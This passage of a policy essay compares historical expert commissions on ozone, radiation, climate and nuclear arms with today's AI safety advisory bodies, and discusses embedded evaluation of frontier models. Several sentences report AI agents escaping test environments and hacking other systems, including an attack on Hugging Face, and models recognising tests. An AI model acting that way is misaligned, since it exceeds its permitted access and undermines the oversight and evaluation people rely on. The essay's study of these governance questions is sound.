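The panel partly answered this criticism in its report. It justified a broad definition by saying that modern systems have different designs but all learn from data, and elsewhere it named design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. Blaming Bengio is also unconvincing, because the OECD's member governments had removed "human-defined" from the OECD's definition in 2023, before the panel existed. A law can hold people responsible even if its definition of AI leaves them out. The AI Act, for example, defines "providers" separately and gives them duties. But Salvaggio is right that the panel dropped objectives from the definition altogether, which the OECD had not done.

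When Guterres presented the report, he told governments, "Do not wait," according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel could not draw that policy conclusion itself. Bengio and his co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, took the findings to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies and others had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to the UN (2026).

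In Geneva, Guterres warned that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up, "including the people building it" (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). He named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities (IISD, 2026). But the meeting could not commit states to any of them, because its only formal product is a summary by the two chairs. The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate, because its chairs must consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. Under the July 2025 draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration.

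### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there, including the United States and China, supported a report on the state of the science and chose Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to lead it. Britain provided the secretariat. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on its risks.

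The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024 and in its first full edition on 29 January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States, China, India, Britain and France, each nominated a member of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The nominees commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what went in. Governments that backed the report therefore took part in the process without necessarily accepting its findings.

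The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, after two short updates the previous autumn. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the EU, but the United States did not. Bengio told *Time* that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. Nine days later, the United States voted against the UN panel.

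The Safety Report did not keep safety at the top of the summits' agenda. Two weeks after the first edition came out, US Vice President JD Vance told the next summit, in Paris, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The organisers had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and in 2026 India hosted an AI Impact Summit.

The International AI Safety Report probably influenced the UN panel. The report's 2025 edition used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The UN panel described the same dilemma in July 2026 and repeated the report's warning that models can recognise tests. Bengio chaired both groups and could easily have brought these ideas to the panel. Because of this connection, agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would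 be.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act borrows wording from governments, not from the experts. In the Bletchley declaration, states warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". European legislators used the same words in recital 110 of the Act and attributed them to "international approaches". They agreed on the law in December 2023, and Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before Bengio's group published anything.

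The Act also called for a code of practice telling developers of general-purpose AI how to comply. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires companies with the most advanced models to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

All but manipulation closely follow risks already listed in recital 110.

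Experts from the other bodies did help write the code. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, and one of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of the Safety Report. Marietje Schaake, who had served on the cyber commission and the UN advisory body, chaired the group on how companies manage risk internally. These experts probably influenced the code a good deal, but they did not need the Safety Report to do so, because the Commission had asked them to draft the rules.

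The companies' own practices explain the code's central duty better than the Safety Report does. The code requires each company to write a safety framework that identifies which capabilities would be dangerous and describes what the company would do if a model reached them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write them. The interim Safety Report appeared only days before that promise, too late to have inspired it. Without the Safety Report, the EU would still have had a legal duty to produce a code, and the drafters could have worked from the same company frameworks.

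### American rules

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The international bodies were probably not the source of these promises, since the administration had opposed one body and withheld its support from the other. There was also an American precedent, as seven companies had told President Biden in July 2023 that they would let outside experts test their models.

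Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Neither international panel could have recommended such a regulator, because neither recommends policy. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an independent body to license advanced AI in September 2023, before either panel existed.

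Recent incidents explain some details of these proposals better than expert advice does. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The UN panel had also warned about agents, but legislators could have learned of the risk from the disclosures alone.

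The Safety Report more plausibly had a small influence on California. In September 2025 the state passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators credited a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, which had used the Safety Report as one of its sources. But Newsom convened the group after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and that bill's supporters would have tried again anyway. If the Safety Report had any effect, it gave Newsom's experts evidence for a compromise that was already likely given California's politics.

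### Chinese rules

China made its main rules on generative AI before any of the three bodies had reported. Its measures for public chatbots and image generators took effect in August 2023, two months before Guterres set up his advisory body. They require providers to keep out content that the government prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the state. Beijing's longstanding control of online speech explains these measures much better than foreign advice does. The same is largely true of a 2025 rule that makes companies label AI-generated content and extends earlier Chinese rules on deepfakes.

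Influence is more plausible in the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidelines that Chinese authorities revised in September 2025. The guidelines cover the danger that people could lose control of AI, a major subject of the Safety Report. Zeng Yi, who also sat on the military commission, was a member of the UN advisory body and China's nominee to the Safety Report, so he could have brought the idea to China. But in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government had already called for AI to remain under human control.

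## When states followed the experts and when they did not

States adopted the experts' wording much more often than they changed their behavior. Nuclear-armed states, for example, accepted some new wording but kept their weapons. Expert advice affected behavior most on ozone and radiation, where the costs were bearable and a rule-making body was already due to decide.

The last column shows the experts' estimated effect on the agenda, official wording and states' conduct, in that order. It excludes anything states would have done anyway.

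| Advice | What it meant for states | Cost to those who had to change | Forum due to decide | Carrier | Earlier shock | Agenda / wording / conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP, 1990 | A lower dose limit for workers | Low for most employers | IAEA and Euratom | Members with posts in national nuclear bodies | None that explains the limit | Small / large / some |
| Ozone assessments, 1985–91 | Evidence for ending CFCs | Moderate, then falling | Montreal Protocol, with scheduled reviews | American officials and company engineers | Ozone hole | Large / some / large |
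| IPCC, since 1990 | Evidence for deep cuts in emissions | Very high | Climate treaties, though states now set their own targets | National climate advisers | None as sudden | Some / some / unclear |
| Palme, 1982 | Common security, and a zone without battlefield nuclear weapons | High | None, as talks had stalled | Arbatov | A new Soviet leader and a weak economy | Moscow: some / some / small. West: almost none |
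| Canberra, Blix and Evans-Kawaguchi, 1996–2009 | A promise to abolish nuclear weapons, and early steps | Very high | NPT conferences, where any member can block | New Agenda Coalition, for Canberra | Nuclear tests in 1995 and 1998 | Small / large in 2000 / almost none |
| Brundtland, 1987 | Growth combined with environmental protection | Low to endorse, high to carry out | General Assembly, then Rio | Brundtland and Strong | Bhopal and Chernobyl | Large / large / unclear |
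| ICISS, 2001 | A duty to prevent mass killing, and tests for using force | Low in the form adopted | World Summit of 2005 | Evans, Annan and African governments | Rwanda and Kosovo | Large / large / small |
| Cyber commission, 2017–19 | No attacks on the internet's core, and limits on other operations | Low for the core, high for spy agencies | EU legislation and UN talks | Dutch and French officials | None to the core | Small / some / none known |
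| Genome editing, 2015–21 | No clinical use for now | Low, as few couples need it | National legislatures and WHO | Academies and former members | Edited babies in 2018 | Small / some / small |
| Military AI, 2025 | Testing and records, and binding rules on nuclear use and incidents | Low for testing, high for binding rules | A summit without legal force | Dutch and Spanish officials | None | Small / small / none known |
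| UN AI bodies and the Safety Report, 2024–26 | New UN institutions, and evidence on risks | Low for a panel, higher for a fund | Talks on the Global Digital Compact | Guterres and Bengio | None comparable | Small / small / none known |

Whether states followed the experts tracked how much they had to give up more closely than anything else in the table. With the possible exception of Moscow, no expert group persuaded a government to give up something it considered vital. But the sacrifice a rule requires can change, and the ozone treaty itself helped make CFCs cheap to replace. States also accept a rule more easily when they give up little, but that doesn't mean the rule has much effect. For example, they could agree not to attack the internet's core partly because they were not attacking it already.

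An existing forum helps put expert advice into practice only if its rules let it reach decisions. The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten their limits by majority vote, while a single objection can block agreement at an NPT review conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three conferences each broke down over one regional issue, and argues that they should stop focusing on such issues. Better advice on disarmament would not have prevented any of those breakdowns.

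Almost every group had a carrier, including the groups that changed little, so having one explains little by itself. The outcome depended on whether the carrier could reach someone with the power to decide. Arbatov briefed Gorbachev for years before it made any difference, because Gorbachev was then in charge of agriculture.

Shocks made governments act, but governments usually addressed the cause of the shock rather than the experts' wider recommendations. Chernobyl led to conventions on nuclear accidents, and He Jiankui's experiment led to a Chinese ban that included none of the criteria experts had just published.

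### Evans's conditions

Evans groups the reasons for a commission's success under its task, its process and its context. His main conditions are these:

- **Clear objectives.** The sponsor knows what problem it wants solved, who should read the report and what those readers could do with it.
- **Leadership.** The chairs keep the argument sharp, settle disputes without retreating into vague compromises, and sell the result.
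- **Membership that includes sceptics.** A group that cannot bridge its own disagreements is unlikely to persuade anyone else.
- **Usable recommendations.** They should be adventurous, but governments should be able to carry them out within a reasonable time.
- **Follow-up.** Members keep promoting the report after it appears.
- **Timing.** Governments are ready to hear something new on the subject.

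He also recommends 12 to 15 members, good staff, wide consultation and readable prose. These conditions come from long experience, but most have clear exceptions.

The cyber commission supports the case for clear objectives. Its first proposal was one sentence about particular kinds of infrastructure, and part of that sentence was in EU law within two years. By contrast, Evans says the 1995 Commission on Global Governance tried to say something about almost everything and is now remembered mainly for its ambition. But Brundtland's commission had a very broad subject, and no other commission's phrase spread further. It also had 21 members by Evans's count, well over his recommended maximum.

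Brundtland fits the condition on leadership. She became prime minister again in her commission's last year, and Evans thinks the extra prestige helped. But Palme also returned to office soon after his report, and his proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone still failed. ICRP's chairmen influenced national law much more than Palme did, though few ministers knew who they were.

To show the value of sceptics, Evans compares the Canberra Commission, which deliberately included them, with Blix's more like-minded group, which had less impact. According to Policy Options, Luck similarly wanted commissions to include a few devil's advocates and to stop ignoring American conservatives and legislators. But Blix's group included William Perry, a former American defence secretary, and retired generals from India and China, so it was not obviously more like-minded than Canberra's. The ozone technology panel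 is a better example of useful disagreement, because engineers from rival companies could catch each other's exaggerations.

The commission on military AI included both campaigners and a former Pentagon official, but this mixed membership did not win it endorsement from Washington or Beijing. Members with opposing views may also leave or dissent. At the Tokyo Forum on nuclear disarmament, which Japan convened in 1998, the Indian participant stopped coming after the second meeting and the Chinese participant dissented from parts of the report, as Evans recalled in 2000. Sceptics who join a commission have usually left office, so persuading them does not change their former ministries' policies.

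A commission may not need a representative membership to win support abroad. Dhanapala complained that only four of the Canberra Commission's 17 members came from developing countries and only one was a woman. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa promoted the commission's ideas anyway.

ICRP's dose limits fit the condition that recommendations be usable, because officials could copy them straight into regulations. ICISS's tests for using force were also concrete, but states removed them and kept the vaguer principle. A precise proposal helps officials who want to act, but it also gives unwilling governments something specific to reject.

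Buitelaar and Ponzio examined three commissions and two campaigns since the mid-1990s in *Mobilizing Smart Coalitions* and found that reformers did better when states and other groups worked together over a long period. ICISS fits this pattern well, and Evans believes its report would almost certainly have "sunk without trace" if Annan had not appointed him to the later panel. The Evans-Kawaguchi commission is an exception, because its intensive lobbying before the 2010 NPT conference achieved little. Lobbying by commissioners seems to matter less than whether some government wants to take their text into the negotiations.

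Bad timing could explain the Palme report's reception in the West, where governments were deploying missiles and had little interest in common security. But the Evans-Kawaguchi report appeared at an unusually good time, when the American president favoured disarmament, and arsenals still hardly changed in response. Evans calls ICISS both a beneficiary and a victim of timing, because it reported after Rwanda and Kosovo but also just after the attacks of 11 September. He could have used those facts to explain either success or failure. It is almost impossible to test whether timing matters unless somebody judges the timing before the outcome is known.

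### Does it matter who the sponsor is?

Evans thinks that a report's success depends on its merits and that who sponsors the commission makes little difference. He has worked for commissions set up by governments, the UN and private foundations, and he found that members behaved in much the same way on all of them.

Australia abandoned the Canberra report, but the report's language still reached a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) document through other countries. Commissions have also disappointed their sponsors. Hans Blix's commission disappointed Sweden, even though Sweden has long supported disarmament.

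But Evans is mainly describing what commissions write and how others receive it, and a sponsor can also promote a commission's proposals to other governments. Dutch diplomats took the cyber commission's norm to the UN. All six governments whose ministries commented on drafts of the military AI report later endorsed the summit document that drew on it. The ozone panels had an even larger advantage, because the states that had asked for their reports were also required to review their own rules. So the sponsor probably has little effect on a report's quality but a considerable effect on whether officials have to respond to it. Luck added that people discount a commission if they think the sponsor settled its conclusions in advance.

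### The same nuclear advice three times

The three nuclear commissions of 1996, 2006 and 2009 come closest to a repeated experiment. They made the same central argument and shared some members, including Dhanapala and Evans. Peace and Health Blog lists Evans as a member of Blix's 2006 commission, but Evans omits it from his own count of the six he was involved in. Given the overlap between the commissions, the commissioners' skill cannot explain much of the difference in results.

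The 1996 Canberra report had the most influence on the wording states used and the 2009 report had the least, even though the 2009 report had the strongest sponsor support and promotion and the 1996 report the weakest. The most likely reason is that in 1998 a group of states needed a middle position to take to the next NPT conference, and the Canberra report supplied one. By 2006 those states had the thirteen steps, which governments had already accepted, and a diplomat would rather quote a promise made by the other side than a new report by retired politicians.

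States changed their wording quickly. In 1998, 18 states voted against the coalition's resolution in the General Assembly. Two years later, after the NPT conference, a modified version passed by 154 votes to 3, with India, Israel and Pakistan opposed, according to Dhanapala. The British minister Peter Hain told Parliament that the 2000 undertaking was "the most explicit pledge ever made" by the nuclear powers to work for complete disarmament (Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

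Governments can also use an agreed text to end discussion of earlier proposals. In February 2002 a peer asked what had happened to the Canberra proposals. Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the agreement of 2000 had "in many ways" overtaken them (Hansard (2002)). She then spoke of the "ultimate goal" of disarmament, although the coalition had fought to keep the word "ultimate" out of the undertaking.

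None of the three reports had much effect on arsenals, which suggests that their differences, such as the sponsor's enthusiasm and the use of target dates, did not affect what nuclear powers did with their weapons. More modest advice did little better. Dhanapala recalls that a US National Academy of Sciences study from the same period proposed limiting each of the two largest powers to about 1,000 warheads in total, and both still have several thousand.

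### One Palme report and two audiences

Soviet and Western leaders could read the same Palme report, so its quality cannot explain why they reacted differently. But Gorbachev adopted its general principle, while NATO governments were responding to its proposal to move particular weapons. Western governments also resisted other regional limits. Lundin, a former Swedish diplomat, notes that they were just as unwilling to discuss a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Nordic countries, because they believed deterrence required them to be ready to use nuclear weapons first.

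Soviet officials may also have needed less persuading than the contrast suggests. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, finds that nobody in the Politburo opposed arms talks by the time Gorbachev took power. Its members wanted to resume them because they feared American missile defences and the new Pershing missiles in Western Europe. Writing while the changes were under way, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1988) linked the Soviet concessions to Gorbachev's restructuring at home. These motives explain a return to negotiations better than they explain large unilateral cuts.

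The comparison suggests only that a report's influence can depend on who holds power and what they already want. A commission has little control over either, but it can make sure its report is available when a more receptive leader comes to power.

### Do powerful states only follow advice they already like?

A simpler theory could replace most of Evans's list: powerful states follow expert advice only when it matches what they already want to do, and weaker states follow the powerful ones or make promises that require little of them. On this view, people mostly notice good leadership and follow-up afterwards, in commissions whose advice happened to suit the major powers.

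Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the outcomes of the ozone and climate treaties depended largely on the United States, and that American officials compared the costs and benefits for their own country. They expected the Montreal Protocol to benefit the United States so much that the cuts would be worthwhile even if no other country made them. The influential estimates for Kyoto showed that cuts made alone would not be worthwhile, and some showed the United States losing even if every party complied. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining the sort of climate treaty that Kyoto became.

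Britain is a useful comparison because its government had access to the same science as the American government. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) points out that Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-destroying chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American position. Economic interests can explain this too. Britain was home to ICI, one of five companies that dominated CFC production. In the 1990s, its power stations were switching from coal to gas for commercial reasons, which made an emissions target cheaper to meet.

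The theory also explains why the nuclear powers refused to disarm, why states removed the tests for using force, why governments ignored the proposed ban on botnets, and why the United States felt free to decline ICRP's limit for workers. It explains what states refused better than any other single explanation.

The theory that states act on their interests is weaker at explaining which expert advice they accepted, partly because governments often learn what their interests are from experts. Sunstein notes that the core justification for American action on ozone was the projected risk to Americans' health. Nobody could have estimated that risk without the atmospheric scientists, so they helped to create the interest that the theory takes as given.

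The outcome also seemed less certain at the time than it does now. Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls that during the 1986 and 1987 talks few observers thought governments could agree on strong controls. He had reason to stress the difficulty of his achievement, but the wide gap between the American and European positions makes his account believable.

Another problem is that one can usually find an interest to fit any result. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, gives less weight to public health than Sunstein does and more to American chemical companies. The spray-can ban of the 1970s had put them at a disadvantage, and they wanted European competitors to face the same limits. Both motives could have mattered, but if either would have confirmed the theory, the theory is hard to prove wrong. Sunstein's version is more convincing than most because it uses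 estimates made before the decision.

Grundmann also doubts that scientific consensus produces strong policy. He notes that the Ozone Trends Panel agreed that ozone was declining but not on why, and that agreement among climate scientists has not led to comparable cuts. He calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a known solution, and climate a "wicked" one, which governments can only manage. The distinction is useful, but he underrates how much the ozone treaty itself made the problem easier to solve.

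Several other decisions are hard to explain by states' interests alone. Four of the nuclear powers voted against the New Agenda resolution in 1998 but accepted its main demand 18 months later. They may have decided that the wording would have no practical consequences for them, but then it is unclear why they had resisted. Interests alone also do not explain the form of Gorbachev's cuts or the five-year averaging in Europe's dose limits.

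States' interests therefore explain roughly how far they were willing to go. The experts had more influence on when states acted and on the numbers and wording they used. On ozone, the experts also changed what governments thought was in their interest.

### Limits of the evidence

The table has 11 cases, but cost, forum, carrier and shock would allow 16 combinations even if each were a yes-or-no question. Adding Evans's six conditions would raise the number of combinations to 1,024. No statistical method could separate the effects of ten factors with so few cases, so the closest comparisons deserve more weight than the overall pattern.

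The cases are also not independent of each other. ICISS copied Brundtland's approach, the Dutch government sponsored the cyber and military AI commissions, and Bengio has led two of the AI groups. If the Netherlands is unusually good at promoting its commissions, for example, two rows of the table reflect the same advantage.

People study these commissions mostly because they are famous or recent, so failures get overlooked. A dozen forgotten commissions may have had clear objectives, energetic chairs and tireless follow-up and still achieved nothing. If so, Evans's conditions would be common features of commissions, not causes of success. To test this, someone would have to rate every commission on his list for these conditions, preferably without knowing its outcome.

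Several causes usually acted at once, and each has its supporters. The Commonwealth Institute, an American research group, traces another route by which ideas reached Gorbachev, through the German researcher Lutz Unterseher and his network on alternative defence. It acknowledges that intermediaries selected and digested the ideas. After an idea had passed through several advisers, even the person who used it might not have known where it came from.

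Testimony has the same weakness. In Spencer's interview, Bahr recalls Arbatov saying that Gorbachev had come to take the commission's ideas for his own. If that is true, the people who carry ideas to a leader most effectively leave the least evidence, because the leader sincerely believes that nobody influenced him. But someone who had done very little to carry the ideas would say the same thing. Documents might settle the matter, but Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped, according to notes of a conversation with him in *Russian Peace and Democracy's Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. According to the same notes, both Arbatov and Shevardnadze credited Palme. Shevardnadze is the better witness because he had not served on the commission.

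Finally, the newer groups have had little time to influence states. In early 1985 anyone assessing the Palme Commission would have called it a failure, and ICRP's 1990 limit took more than nine years to reach British law. Well-known ideas can also lose prominence. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* notes that people now seldom mention the responsibility to protect, except to complain occasionally that nobody has invoked it. The low ratings for the AI bodies could therefore rise, and some of the high ratings for older commissions could fall.

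## What AI safety advisory bodies can learn

The founders of an AI advisory body can choose its mandate, members, schedule and audience, but they cannot control how much states would have to give up. The older cases help with those choices, although AI differs from the earlier technologies in ways that sometimes change which choice is best.

A few companies hold much of the evidence about advanced AI. British scientists found the ozone hole with their own instruments and didn't need a chemical company's permission, but outsiders can test an AI company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that companies also own much of the latest data on what advanced systems can do and how people use them.

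AI capabilities also change within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). A list of things that AI models cannot do may therefore be wrong before officials read it, whereas a dose limit can stay sensible for a decade.

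The leading states also see AI as a source of power. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, criticizes some countries for using export controls to seek strategic advantage. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than CFCs, but private companies build it and most of its uses are civilian.

### Recommendations and government approval

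Precise recommendations worked for the International Commission on Radiological Protection, but states rejected the tests for using force proposed by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS). The ozone panels achieved more than ICISS by only assessing evidence, but they had the support of a treaty that required its parties to review its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The UN's AI panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and no similar treaty requires states to review limits on AI.

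An AI safety advisory body could follow the ozone technology panel, which estimated what cuts were feasible, by estimating what different rules would achieve. For example, it could count how many known incidents involved models that companies had not yet released, since a rule covering only released models would have missed those incidents. That would give legislators a number they could use without the body telling them what to do.

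Whether governments should approve the text is harder to decide. Pouget and colleagues wanted governments as deeply involved in a UN report on AI as they are in the IPCC's reports, because officials who help write a finding are more likely to accept it. They expected this to be slow and to risk diluting the findings, so they also proposed a separate yearly report by independent scientists on the most advanced systems. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might provide less information about AI's risks and still lack the authority that comes from involving governments. The panel that the UN created a year later is close to such a process.

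Even so, later events suggest that governments should not control the final wording. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts whom governments nominated gave only technical feedback, so Bengio could publish the second Safety Report without American endorsement. Under line-by-line approval, American delegates could have held up any sentence about American companies. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, is a partial compromise. Governments help to set the scope of its reports and approve the summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. An AI body could let governments choose some of the questions and comment on drafts while scientists decide the answers.

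### Company experts and disagreement

The success of the ozone technology panel is a good reason to include company experts on AI advisory bodies, but most of the panel's engineers came from companies that used CFCs. The closest equivalents in AI are the banks, hospitals and software firms that use models, not the companies that develop them.

Developers know more than outsiders, but there are so few developers that almost any finding about the most advanced models helps or hurts a particular company. The ozone engineers withheld information in the same situation. Developers' employees could therefore advise on technical questions, while people without ties to developers decide on the findings.

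Diplomats find a unanimous text easier to quote, but commissioners sometimes reach unanimity by leaving out the hardest question, as the Canberra Commission did when it omitted a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. AI experts disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced systems and how soon this might happen, so a statement on the subject that they could all sign would give governments little information.

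IPCC reports can include comments from dissenting authors or reviewers, as Bommasani notes. The interim Safety Report of 2024 included a brief dissent from Ireland's representative, who thought its general tone "excessively negative". An AI body could seek agreement on what tests have found and report the range of opinion on what will happen next. A government that wants to do nothing can quote the dissenters, but the quotes will be less misleading if the report says how many members hold each view.

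### Schedule, audience and follow-up

The UN panel's yearly schedule leaves little time to find mistakes, though AI might speed up the work. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists used an AI assistant to assess the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. The assessment took about 46 hours of work over five weeks. But they planned only ten pages, and their subject had a large peer-reviewed literature, whereas much important AI research is never peer reviewed. A panel that used a company's model to help assess that company would also have a conflict of interest.

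When a report comes out probably matters more than how often the body publishes. The ozone assessments came out before scheduled decisions, while at least one of the IPCC's next reports will probably come too late for the Paris Agreement's global stocktake. It makes sense for an AI advisory body to publish a report each year before the UN dialogue on AI governance, and to issue a short correction whenever an important finding stops being true.

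Summits gave Brundtland's and ICISS's ideas an audience no regulator could have given them. AI summits have been less dependable. Bommasani notes that at the 2023 summit Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address the full spectrum of AI risk, little more than a year before Vance dismissed the subject in Paris.

Regulators specifically need advice on how to model AI risks. The EU's code of practice requires developers to model the risks of their most advanced systems using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are, and that California's law also leaves the details largely open. A body that supplied a usable method could have the kind of influence ICRP had with its dose limits. Developing one would be hard, because nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose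 AI system might fail, as engineers can for a reactor.

The older cases give mixed evidence on whether follow-up helps. An AI body needs years of funding mainly to update its findings as they go out of date, and secondarily to promote them.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Relying on such money could compromise an advisory body, because it would depend on the companies it was supposed to assess.

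### Getting evidence from companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo wants to do this earlier testing itself, but it is right that testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that happens during development.

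For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. This arrangement is the closest precedent for an advisory body because one evaluator could ask four competitors the same questions. METR stated that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the report.

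METR's staff then worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

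Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove information in certain categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts are justified. In March, METR (2026) had already compared the full and published versions of an Anthropic risk report and assessed the scope of the cuts and the reasons for them. In November, METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

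OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests, and Apollo is sending six people for four months. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

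According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. Any advisory body should insist on the same right, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether it found no problem or was unable to look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI some credit for admitting outsiders when nobody forced it to, but this also means that OpenAI can stop admitting them.

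An international panel could not simply copy these arrangements. American companies would be very unlikely to open their systems to a group with members from rival states, and Chinese companies would have the same worry. The panel could instead send the same questions to trusted evaluators in each country and publish their answers, with a description of what the evaluators withheld. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that government AI safety institutes may get the closest access only to models developed in their own countries, so they would have to accept each other's results. The United States and China have little of the trust this requires. National laws that guarantee access would at least stop companies from withdrawing it.

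### Proposals for new institutions

Company leaders helped design some of the early proposals. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel*, proposed a body to spread validated research on AI safety and build agreement about the most important risks. The group included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They did not settle how to fund the panel or keep it out of politics. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI, with the IPCC, IPBES and the ozone science panel as possible models.

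Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for their independent yearly report. The network of AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had weaker funding. The World Internet Conference preferred to put the UN at the centre of the whole system. This would give developing countries more influence, but UN agencies compete for mandates and money. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that partly because of this competition, governments limited the UN to administrative support for its own AI panel.

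Copying the IPCC would be difficult. Pouget and colleagues, who favoured it as a model for the UN, admitted that similar bodies have not gained the same standing and that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. Even a perfect copy would inform states better without giving them a stronger reason to act.

Some want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its problems. Software is harder to inspect than uranium because it is easy to copy and changes quickly. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

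Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly as a warning. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could see an American plan for AI the same way.

Computer chips are easier to monitor than software, because they are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones. Scholefield and colleagues build on this in proposing a conditional AI safety treaty, which would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the developer manages risk. If the AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make the developer pause.

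Earlier proposals put the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The institutes would set the number and revise it as developers learned to do more with less computation, much like an ICRP with legal powers. The treaty would also require governments to respond to the experts' findings, as they had to with the ozone panels. But it would need both the United States and China to take part, and the United States has voted against a UN panel that cannot even make recommendations. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after concrete harm, so they want developers to start reporting incidents now.

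### An incident-reporting rule on two routes

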